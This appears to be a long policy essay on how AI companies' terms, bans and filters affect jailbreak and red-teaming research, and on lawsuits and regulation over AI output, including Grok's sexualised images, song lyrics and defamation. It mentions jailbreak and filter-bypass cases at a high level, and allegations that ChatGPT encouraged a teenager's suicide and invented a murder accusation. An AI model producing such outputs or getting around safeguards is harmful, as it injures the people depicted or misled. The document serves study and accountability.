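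Retraining is also only a partial fix for jailbreaks and hacking skills. A company that runs its own service can combine retraining with classifiers, account limits and monitoring, and each may catch what the others miss. Fable's new classifier was a reasonable choice because Anthropic could not have removed the skill Amazon's researchers used without making the model worse at finding and fixing bugs.

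A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on filters, because anyone can run the model without them. It has to repair the model before release, and it can't recall the model if the repairs turn out to be inadequate.

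## What do these bans do to independent researchers?

Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a company has fixed its model or only blocked some prompts, but they usually have to send the prompts the company has forbidden. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok, for example, had to request the kind of images that xAI said it had blocked. Such requests look the same to the company as requests from someone trying to abuse the model.

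The company can end a researcher's test by closing the account. Longpre and colleagues point out that people can use a search engine without logging in and can read what others post on many social networks, but the leading AI models require an account and their answers are private. Grok's public account on X was an exception, so AI Forensics could study its images.

### What the terms allowed in 2024

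Longpre and colleagues, 23 researchers with experience testing AI systems, compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. Most companies' terms banned common research methods such as jailbreaking. Some promised not to sue people who reported flaws in good faith, but these promises mainly covered traditional security problems, such as a way to break into another user's account.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users any reason for a block | Had an appeals process |
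|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, including leaks of Llama 2's training data | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but its policy allowed attacks on the model if users reported harmful results immediately | No | No | No |

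Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises offer little protection to someone whose findings embarrass the company. OpenAI added its protection for academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper, but Longpre and colleagues still found it unclear which activities the new wording covered.

### The effects that researchers describe

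The paper bases its account of how these rules affect research on informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, not on a survey. The main fear they describe is losing access, because someone whose account is closed over one project also loses it for every other project. Many researchers therefore wait until someone else has run a similar test, then copy the methods. Some choose milder problems, such as prompts that produce bad text, and avoid images or models that operate tools. Those who find a flaw don't know how much they may publish, so some share the details only with close contacts. The public then learns about the flaw late, and other groups can't check the finding.

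Some companies run access programmes that give selected researchers free credits or deeper access. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped with an application, and people without contacts there sometimes got no reply. Longpre and colleagues suggest that part of this may be a backlog, because companies had assigned few staff to these programmes.

These discussions can't show how common any of this is. All the participants had chosen to do safety research, so the group left out anyone the rules had deterred entirely, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. The participants were also arguing for a remedy, which could make the problem look bigger.

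Supporters of legal protection for security research had little firmer evidence to offer US officials later that year. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), one such group, argued that the large number of signatures on an open letter showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatories were evidently worried, but they may not have changed their research. A closer parallel comes from social media, where more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Musk might sue them, according to a 2023 news report cited by Longpre and colleagues.

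The bans have not stopped jailbreak research, since the paper cites about 20 studies of such vulnerabilities. They probably have more effect on who does the research and which systems researchers choose. Much of the work is on OpenAI's models, which have many users, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and attack on their own computers without risking an account. However, Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if they used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

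### Midjourney's suspensions

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and reported that Midjourney suspended people most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, except in the case of Reid Southen, a film concept artist and one of the paper's authors.

In December 2023, Southen posted images from version 6 of Midjourney's image generator that closely resembled scenes from films. Midjourney promptly banned him and wiped his account, according to DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023). The Decoder reported that he told followers the company had deleted images because of his comments and had also removed him from its group on Discord, a chat service. Longpre and colleagues say that Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave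 no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

Most of this is Southen's own account, and Midjourney may have had reasons he did not report. But other people confirmed his findings. Marcus and Southen published a larger set of Midjourney images of recognisable actors and characters in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, and Marcus notes that a journalist at Tom's Hardware got broadly the same results.

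Midjourney also added a clause to its terms, quoted by DailyAI, that said users may not "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatened legal action or a permanent ban. The word "try" matters to researchers because they test whether a model copies films by trying to make it copy them. The clause makes no exception for someone who does this only to show that it is possible.

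The ban and the clause did not change what the model could draw. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes how Disney and Universal sued Midjourney for copyright infringement in June 2025. Film studios can sue without an active Midjourney account, but Southen needed one to continue his tests.

Midjourney also banned Boucher, a user who had drawn attention to a gap in its filters. He presumed the company was reacting to an article about him in The Debrief. Reporters at the Daily Dot then opened an account to check his finding, and several ordinary requests for beach photographs passed the filters.

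Midjourney's ban on a video editor who posted as JTB is easier to defend. In 2023 he shared fake pictures, including one with a caption saying it showed a well-known politician cheating on his wife, to show that people could get around image generators' safeguards. Dataconomy (2023) praised the ban as a sign of the company's commitment to fighting misinformation. His pictures could have misled people whatever he intended, and he could have made the same point by sending them to the company or a journalist.

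### Findings that others can't repeat

A patch can affect more people than a ban on one researcher, because it can stop everyone else from checking a finding. OpenAI did not explain how it had patched the repetition attack on ChatGPT, so a reporter who tried the prompt could not tell from the refusal alone whether the researchers had made a mistake or OpenAI had blocked the prompt. The researchers had kept ChatGPT's outputs and matched them against text on the public web, so they still had evidence after the patch. Evidence of a jailbreak is often weaker because anyone can fake a screenshot of a harmful answer.

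Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a company has patched a flaw. Suppose a prompt gets past a model's safeguards 5% of the time. A second group that tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of getting only refusals (0.95^20), even if the company has changed nothing. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%, so 100 refusals would be good evidence of a patch. But sending a forbidden request 100 times may well get the group's account banned.

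A research group that is sure something has changed may still not know whether the company retrained the model or added a filter. Longpre and colleagues say researchers often need lasting access to a fixed version of a model and access to the version from before its safety training. Companies that keep their weights private rarely offer this.

A hidden restriction is worse for research than a refusal, because it can produce a false measurement that nobody questions. Claude Fable 5 had a hidden limit on its help with AI development. Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still answered questions about this work, but Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answers. The affected tasks included preparing training data and building the systems that train large models, according to Silicon Canals. Anyone who tested Fable's skill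 at these tasks would have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

Anthropic had disclosed the restriction, but only in a paragraph of a 319-page document. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called Anthropic "anti-science".

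Anthropic's solution shows that a company can tell users when a filter has intervened. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that users would see a notice every time Fable passed such a request to the older Opus 4.8, and that programmers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. With that information, a researcher can count the filter's refusals separately from the model's own. It also helps attackers, who learn which safeguard they have to get past, but without it researchers have to guess what they are measuring.

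### Why companies keep the bans

Companies have good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be doing research, because an attacker can make the same claim and the company can't check it by reading the prompts. Anthropic makes this argument about penetration testing and writing exploits, where legitimate and harmful work differ mainly in who is doing it and with whose permission. It said it expected to block such requests on Fable until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

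That restriction affects people who use a model to find flaws in other software, as well as those who test the model itself. Anthropic's list of blocked work includes bug bounties, so Fable may refuse to help someone who has the system owner's permission.

Publishing a jailbreak can also do harm. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores higher once it is public. Researchers therefore have a good reason to wait while the company works on a repair, but a company that never repairs the flaw shouldn't be able to keep it secret indefinitely.

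Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely, although many researchers still hesitated to test its models. Loose enforcement allows a lot of useful work to continue, but it protects researchers less than permission would, because they can't safely plan a year's work when the company might start applying the rule next month. A company that ignores most breaches can also choose to punish those that embarrass it.

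Some researchers do get permission. OpenAI gave advance approval for the experiments that recovered part of its models' weights, and it gave free credits to the team that extracted training data through fine-tuning. Both projects produced detailed evidence that would have been difficult to get without the company's help. But OpenAI asked the first team to withhold some results. Both teams also had members at Google DeepMind, who were probably more likely to get an answer than an artist with no industry connections.

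### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. One, a legal safe harbor, would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Under the proposal, the company would treat good-faith testing as authorised, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms that forbid the testing.

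In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposed other people's data, they would have to stop, report the exposure and delete their copies.

This protection would depend on what researchers did, not on who they were, and they might have to justify their conduct in court afterwards. An attacker who misused a model would not be protected. That answers part of the companies' objection about impostors, but the threat of a lawsuit deters only people the company can identify and sue.

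A company's promise also would not prevent criminal prosecution. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images even for testing, so Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors.

A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. Researchers would register a project before starting it, giving their institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the company's monitoring later flagged the account, staff could compare the activity with the registration. They could suspend an unregistered account as usual. Researchers could appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the company would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

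Universities and non-profits could approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse through their own API keys, which would spare companies the work of vetting everyone. Longpre and colleagues warn that this would work poorly if companies chose only a few partners or excluded critical ones. It also might not have helped Southen, because a working artist may have no institution to vouch for him, and someone who comes across a flaw by accident can't register the project beforehand.

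### The Copyright Office's answer

In October 2024 US officials rejected a request to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI from section 1201. Supporters wanted to test generative AI for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. According to the Federal Register (2024), opponents called the proposal too broad and premature. The NTIA, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, supported a version of the proposal and accepted researchers' statements that section 1201 had a "chilling effect" on their work.

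The head of the Copyright Office disagreed, concluding that an exemption would not solve the problems because they came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said in a comment published in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption* (2024) that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says officials also found too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred researchers.

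The US Copyright Office's reasoning helped researchers more than the result did. Alger (2024) reported in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* that the office made clear that common AI research techniques do not violate the DMCA. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy therefore called the decision a partial win. Some doubt remains because the NTIA thought certain prompts could count as getting around a technical lock.

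The decision did nothing about account suspensions or claims under other laws. If the Copyright Office was right that the main obstacle is the companies' control of their platforms, only the companies or new legislation can remove it. The Librarian of Congress, who made the final decision, agreed that Congress and regulators needed to address the subject.

### Protections and access in 2026

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a voluntary legal safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Customers that adopt the standard terms promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support the researcher if somebody else sues over the authorised work.

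The terms cover attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which older promises mostly left out. HackerOne also says that a company should neither be the only judge of good faith nor withdraw protection afterwards. Both points resemble what Longpre and colleagues had asked for, and HackerOne lists *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) among the recommendations it follows.

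Customers have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for traditional security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which systems a programme covers. HackerOne's listed promises also don't include keeping a researcher's account open, although an exemption from the terms would remove a common reason for closing it.

Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but its own bug bounty rules of May 2026 are more restrictive. Anthropic still decides in its "sole determination" whether a researcher has made a good-faith effort. The bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, which the company asks people to report by email. It is unclear whether Anthropic's promise not to sue protects someone who reports a jailbreak this way. An older disclosure policy, which Anthropic (2026) closed in May, explicitly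 excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell anyone that a vulnerability exists until the company gives written permission. Anthropic says it supports the right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but its rules set no deadline. Under the practice that Nasr and colleagues followed with OpenAI, researchers can publish after 90 days whether or not the company agrees, which gives the company a reason to act.

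Anthropic accepts reports of some jailbreaks through other channels. A form on its help site, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, takes universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. The programme it opened after Fable's suspension takes cybersecurity jailbreaks, and the company said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It has also offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on an unreleased system, starting with researchers from its earlier bounty programme. These channels focus on the most dangerous misuse, so someone with a finding like Southen's would have to use the general email address.

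OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap. Its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and its usage policies forbid unsolicited testing, so a person who looks for a jailbreak on their own initiative may break the rules and earn nothing.

Companies have been more willing to give trusted organisations access to powerful models. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. After the suspension in June, the US government approved the return of Mythos for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic continued to discuss access for other partners, including those abroad. But Glasswing is meant to help its members defend software, so it does little for outsiders who want to check Anthropic's claims about its models.

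Connections can also affect how quickly anyone acts on a finding. Amazon, a Glasswing partner, could take its concerns about Fable to the US Treasury Secretary, while Mindgard's report to OpenAI got only an automated reply.

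## Who is accountable when the company blames the prompt?

The terms that let a company suspend a researcher also give it an argument in court. If the terms forbade the prompt, the company can say the user caused the harmful answer. Judges in Germany and England have rejected versions of this argument in copyright and trade mark cases. American courts have mostly ruled on which claims may go ahead. Neither Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, nor the European Commission has reached a final decision on Grok.

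### The New York Times and the "hack"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. It attached 100 examples in which GPT-4, given part of an article, continued it almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court in New York to dismiss parts of the case, alleging that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had used "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". OpenAI said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. A lawyer for the newspaper replied that the so-called hacking was simply a search for evidence of copying.

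Any customer could have typed the prompts described in OpenAI's motion, so "hack" is a strong word for them. OpenAI also wrote that the Times had exploited a bug that OpenAI had promised to address, which amounts to admitting a vulnerability. The prompts contained parts of the articles, but the model supplied the rest. The later fine-tuning attack on GPT-4 also recovered parts of several Times articles, so the wording must have come from the model's weights.

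OpenAI's argument is stronger on how often ordinary users receive copied articles. The Times accuses OpenAI of contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping others infringe copyright. If only the newspaper's own investigators ever obtained articles this way, OpenAI did not help anyone else infringe.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the contributory claim and the main claims go ahead and dismissed some others. He found it plausible that users were infringing the newspaper's copyright and that OpenAI knew or had reason to know. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Stein did not decide whether the Times had hacked anything.

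ChatGPT's logs could help settle the matter. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, which the news organisations wanted partly to rebut the hacking allegation. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. If one conversation in a million reproduced a news article, a random sample of that size would contain about 20 of them. OpenAI could fairly call such copying rare, but at the same rate a billion conversations would produce about a thousand copies.

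### Song lyrics in Munich

A regional court in Munich dealt with the question of blame more directly in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, and that users are responsible for ChatGPT's answers because it produces them only when somebody writes a prompt.

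The court rejected both arguments. It held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, that this counted as copying them, and that the legal exception for text and data mining did not apply. It also held that OpenAI, not the users, was responsible for the lyrics in the answers. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them, while the users had only asked simple questions.

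Someone who asks for the words of a song contributes little more than its title. The Munich ruling therefore does not show how the court would decide a case in which a user pasted in half the lyrics or spent hours getting past a safeguard. OpenAI's description of the Times's prompts would be more relevant there. The ruling also came from a court of first instance, so higher courts can overturn it.

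### A death and the terms of use

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son over months of conversations and helped him plan his death.

In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, citing terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and barred all users from seeking help to harm themselves or bypassing safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as the company had designed it to work. The complaint and the answer set out what each side intends to prove, and neither is a court finding.

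OpenAI's terms are weak protection against the family of a 16-year-old, because minors can generally cancel contracts. OpenAI mainly uses the terms to show that the user misused its product. But under California's product liability law, misuse clears a manufacturer completely only if it was too extraordinary to foresee, and a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it. A jury may still consider the user's conduct when it divides responsibility, so the defence could reduce what OpenAI has to pay even if OpenAI loses the case.

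The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, but the company did not end the conversations. If they can prove this, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that he was responsible, because its own system had detected the forbidden use while it was happening.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. A user's promise not to discuss self-harm does not prevent that degradation. Microsoft faced a similar weakness in Bing in 2023 and capped the length of conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the lawsuit, which at least added a restriction to the product itself.

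### X and the people who prompt Grok

X publicly took the same position on Grok. At the start of January 2026, while users were flooding the @Grok account with requests to undress people, X's Safety account warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who had uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026).

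X was right that these users may have broken the law. Someone who deliberately requests sexual images of a child shouldn't escape punishment because a machine made them. But a person who uploads a picture already has it, whereas @Grok made the pictures and published them. The company can still be responsible for its tool when the user is guilty, and punishing the user doesn't explain why the tool produced the images.

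X also could not have relied on punishment alone. The New York Times estimated that @Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Many may have been legal, but somebody would have had to sort through them to find the illegal ones, which by then would already have been public. X restricted the account within days, so it evidently did not think warnings were enough.

### Blocked prompts as a remedy

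A company can instead accept some responsibility and argue that a filter has solved the problem. In the English case of Getty Images v Stability AI, Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty also claimed that the generator's output copied particular photographs, but it dropped this claim during the trial in June 2025, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples. The block had already given Getty most of what it could have obtained from a court order on those outputs.

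That was a reasonable decision for a company in the middle of an expensive trial, but it does not mean the judge approved the block as a repair. She did not have to decide whether other prompts would produce similar pictures. Stability had also published weights for Stable Diffusion, and a block on its own service does not affect copies that other people run.

Getty also dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. In November 2025 it lost most of the remaining case. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that the model itself was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty later got permission to appeal on that point.

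Getty did win a narrow part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes added Getty's or iStock's watermark to pictures. Stability argued that users were responsible because they controlled the prompts. The judge disagreed. Like the Munich court, she held the company responsible because it had chosen the training data, which in this case included watermarked pictures.

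The two courts disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain a copy, which affects whether a filter can be a full remedy. The Munich court treated the memorised lyrics as copies in their own right, so the infringement in the weights would continue even if OpenAI blocked every request for them. In the English judge's view, Stable Diffusion's weights contained no copy, so a company that controlled the output well enough would have nothing left to remove. The facts also differed, since GEMA showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce particular lyrics, while the English judge was dealing with a model that she found had not stored the pictures.

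The American case Concord v Anthropic led to a binding commitment to keep a filter in place. Several music publishers sued in October 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics, and they asked for an immediate court order. In January 2025 the judge approved a stipulation, an agreement between the two sides that the court can enforce. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to future models. If the publishers found the guardrails were failing, they could notify Anthropic, which then had to investigate and respond. Anthropic did not admit wrongdoing.

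The agreement protected the publishers better than a block on a few prompts would have. Anthropic couldn't quietly remove the filter or leave it out of the next model, and the publishers had a way to report a new exploit and get a response. But the agreement covered only Claude's answers, and did not require Anthropic to remove lyrics from the weights or stop training on them. The publishers continued to fight over training, and in March 2025 the judge refused to order an immediate halt to it.

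She also dismissed the publishers' claim that Anthropic was contributing to infringement by its users, though she let them revise it. Their examples came from prompts that they or their agents had written, so they had not adequately shown that other users were infringing. OpenAI's complaint about the Times is strongest on this point, because a test can prove that a model can reproduce a text without proving that customers use it that way. The publishers revised the claim, and in October 2025 the judge let it go ahead.

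### Hiding a false statement

Filters are harder to defend as a remedy when the model makes false statements about a person. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have mistakes corrected and data erased. The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rights in two complaints against OpenAI.

The first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could block certain prompts, such as the person's name. That would stop ChatGPT from giving any information about the person, including what was accurate.

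The second and more serious complaint, from March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his children, and had mixed this with correct details, including his home town and the number of his children. After OpenAI connected ChatGPT to web search, it stopped repeating the story. But noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model, and that a company cannot satisfy the law by hiding false data from users while continuing to process it. It asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to fine-tune the model.

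Both complaints present noyb's reading of the law, not a ruling. The second also assumes that the model contains the false story in some form. A model can assemble such a story from general patterns, much as it can generate a phone number that was not in its training data. If that happened here, the model may have no stored falsehood to correct, only a tendency to invent such stories. Fine-tuning the model might make the invention less likely, but so might giving it a reliable search result.

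In late 2024, ChatGPT had a hard-coded filter that blocked certain names, including those of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor who had written that ChatGPT falsely accused him of sexual harassment. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating such stories, which probably helped the people accused sooner than any retraining would have. But OpenAI did not correct anything by adding a name to the list, and ChatGPT could no longer tell people that the accusation was false or discuss the person's work.

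An American court has accepted warnings to users as part of a defence against a defamation claim. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that somebody had accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes and had quickly established that the story was false. OpenAI's terms carried similar warnings. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage, so the case doesn't mean that a disclaimer is always enough. A warning can stop a reader from believing a false statement, which is important in defamation, but it doesn't make the statement accurate, as noyb says data protection law requires.

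### Grok before the regulators

Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. When X announced restrictions on the @Grok account a few days later, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open because it wanted to find out what had gone wrong as well as stop the images.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) lists the duties that Ofcom is examining under the UK's Online Safety Act. X had to take appropriate steps to prevent people in the UK from seeing the most serious illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and to remove illegal content swiftly once it knew about it. It also had to update its risk assessment before changing the service. This last duty could matter a great deal, because X added its "Edit Image" button just before the flood of requests. If X did not assess the risk beforehand, it would still have breached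 that duty, even if it added filters in January.

The Act deals mainly with what people encounter on a service, and only indirectly with the model that made it. Katten, another law firm, explains that an AI-generated picture shared on a social network counts as user content, just as a person's own picture would. The Act does not cover chatbots that let users interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of how the Act treats chatbots. Its investigation could therefore cover a picture posted on X, but not the making of that picture in the app.

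Ofcom confirmed, in response to an information request made in January, that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI (*Freedom of Information request*). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that by October the investigation had reached the stage where Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom had also found that some people who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X changed its systems, and Ofcom said it would keep monitoring the age checks but focus the rest of the investigation on illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints.

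Ofcom narrowed its investigation because X changed its age checks, but kept it open despite X's restrictions on Grok. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it will issue a provisional decision with its evidence, and X can respond before the decision becomes final. Ofcom could then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. On December 3, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described the outcome as undecided. Vergnolle had examined X's three annual risk reports for a forthcoming study and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area"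 but classed its spread as low risk.

X may argue that Grok is a separate product and didn't belong in those reports. Vergnolle concludes from their legal and technical links that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, X could be in breach for failing to assess the risk, regardless of its user terms. The Commission would not need to establish how xAI trained Grok, although it could still ask whether X's safeguards were adequate for the risk.

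The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the same law in a separate case. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, explain that the fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department. The dispute shows how long the Grok case could last even after a decision.

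California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of xAI on January 14, 2026. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of sexual images of children and of intimate images made without consent. Neither step was a finding that xAI had broken the law. The lawsuits that two US attorneys general filed over Grok's "spicy mode" also make allegations, and the claims Vergnolle mentions, that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out standard guardrails, are allegations too.

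Canada's Privacy Commissioner went further than any of these bodies by publishing findings in June 2026. The Commissioner asked the companies for evidence that their filters worked and concluded that they had not provided enough. A regulator can do this without access to the model's weights, as long as the company has to prove that its filters work.

### The European ban on nudification tools

The newest European rule concerns the tool directly. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. EU lawmakers added the ban through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A company may not offer such a system in the EU if either of two conditions applies:

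1. The system is intended to make this material.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The second condition is the relevant one for a general image generator such as Grok's. It depends first on what the system can do. A company cannot avoid it simply by forbidding nude pictures of real people in its terms, because the law requires technical safety measures and other safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The company must also allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee, and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

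But a company doesn't have to remove the ability from the model. The lawmakers' explanatory notes list measures that could count, including cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The notes also list prompt guardrails, filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse. Measures are adequate under the notes if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so input restrictions that meet this standard are acceptable.

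Suppose an image generator blocks the word "undress", but anyone can get the same picture with an obvious synonym. The blocklist would almost certainly be inadequate. The company foresaw the problem, since it blocked the word, and users can still easily reproduce the picture by rewording the prompt, which is not a technical modification of the system. If the company then added a classifier that stopped nearly all such requests and checked the finished pictures, it would have a much better case, even without changing the model's weights. It would also have to respond when someone reported a new way to get around the safeguards.

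"Reliably" and "sufficiently reduce" leave room for disagreement. One harmful picture in a thousand attempts may be a good result for a small service, but it would mean many victims on a service as large as X. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. A clear error rate, measured against a specified kind of attacker, would make the rule easier to follow and enforce, and would fit Amer and colleagues' advice on filters.

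Under the notes, corrective measures for models with public weights should take account of how the company released the system. The condition about "significant technical modification" may also protect a developer whose model makes these images only after someone else retrains it, but it would be less help to one whose published model made them in response to plain requests.

The ban would not have covered much of what users did with Grok in January. For adults, it applies only to pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the notes exclude partially nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. A realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini would usually fall outside the ban, however humiliating. Most of the pictures Reuters requested would too, because the reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex, and the people in the photographs had in fact consented.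 Other laws may still apply to such pictures.

### Users under the ban

The same law also sets separate conditions for "providers", which develop these systems or put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. According to the notes, this includes a deployer who gets round a company's safeguards.

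A deployer who does that may be at fault, but the provider may be too, depending on whether it had adequate safeguards and corrected them when they failed. X's statement in January, by contrast, mentioned only the consequences for users.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home is therefore probably outside this ban, although his conduct may be a crime under other laws. The ban affects private users mainly through the pressure it puts on companies.

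The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception where national law provides a defence. According to the notes, this can include red teaming to check whether a system complies. Without that protection, researchers who test systems risk committing a crime. The exception depends on each country's law, and it doesn't address whether the company may close a tester's account. For pictures of adults, testers can follow the Reuters method and use photographs of colleagues who have explicitly consented to the pictures the testers intend to make.

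The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and that individuals can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Jarovsky notes that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small businesses, so an app maker with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000.

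Small app makers can also disappear and reopen under another name, so it makes sense to target the services through which people find their apps. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. It used the Digital Services Act because these companies distribute or advertise the tools without necessarily making them.

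### Who examines the model?

The table separates proceedings that reach the model itself from those that deal only with its output or with the service around it.

| Proceeding | Stage | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times v OpenAI | Rulings in April 2025 and January 2026 on which claims and evidence to allow | Training and output |
| GEMA v OpenAI | First-instance ruling, November 2025 | Lyrics in the weights and in the answers |
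| Raine v OpenAI | Claims filed in August 2025 and OpenAI's answer in November | The design of ChatGPT and the user's conduct |
| Getty v Stability AI | Ruling, November 2025, with permission to appeal | Whether the weights are a copy, and watermarks in the output |
| Concord v Anthropic, the stipulation | Approved in January 2025 | Output only |
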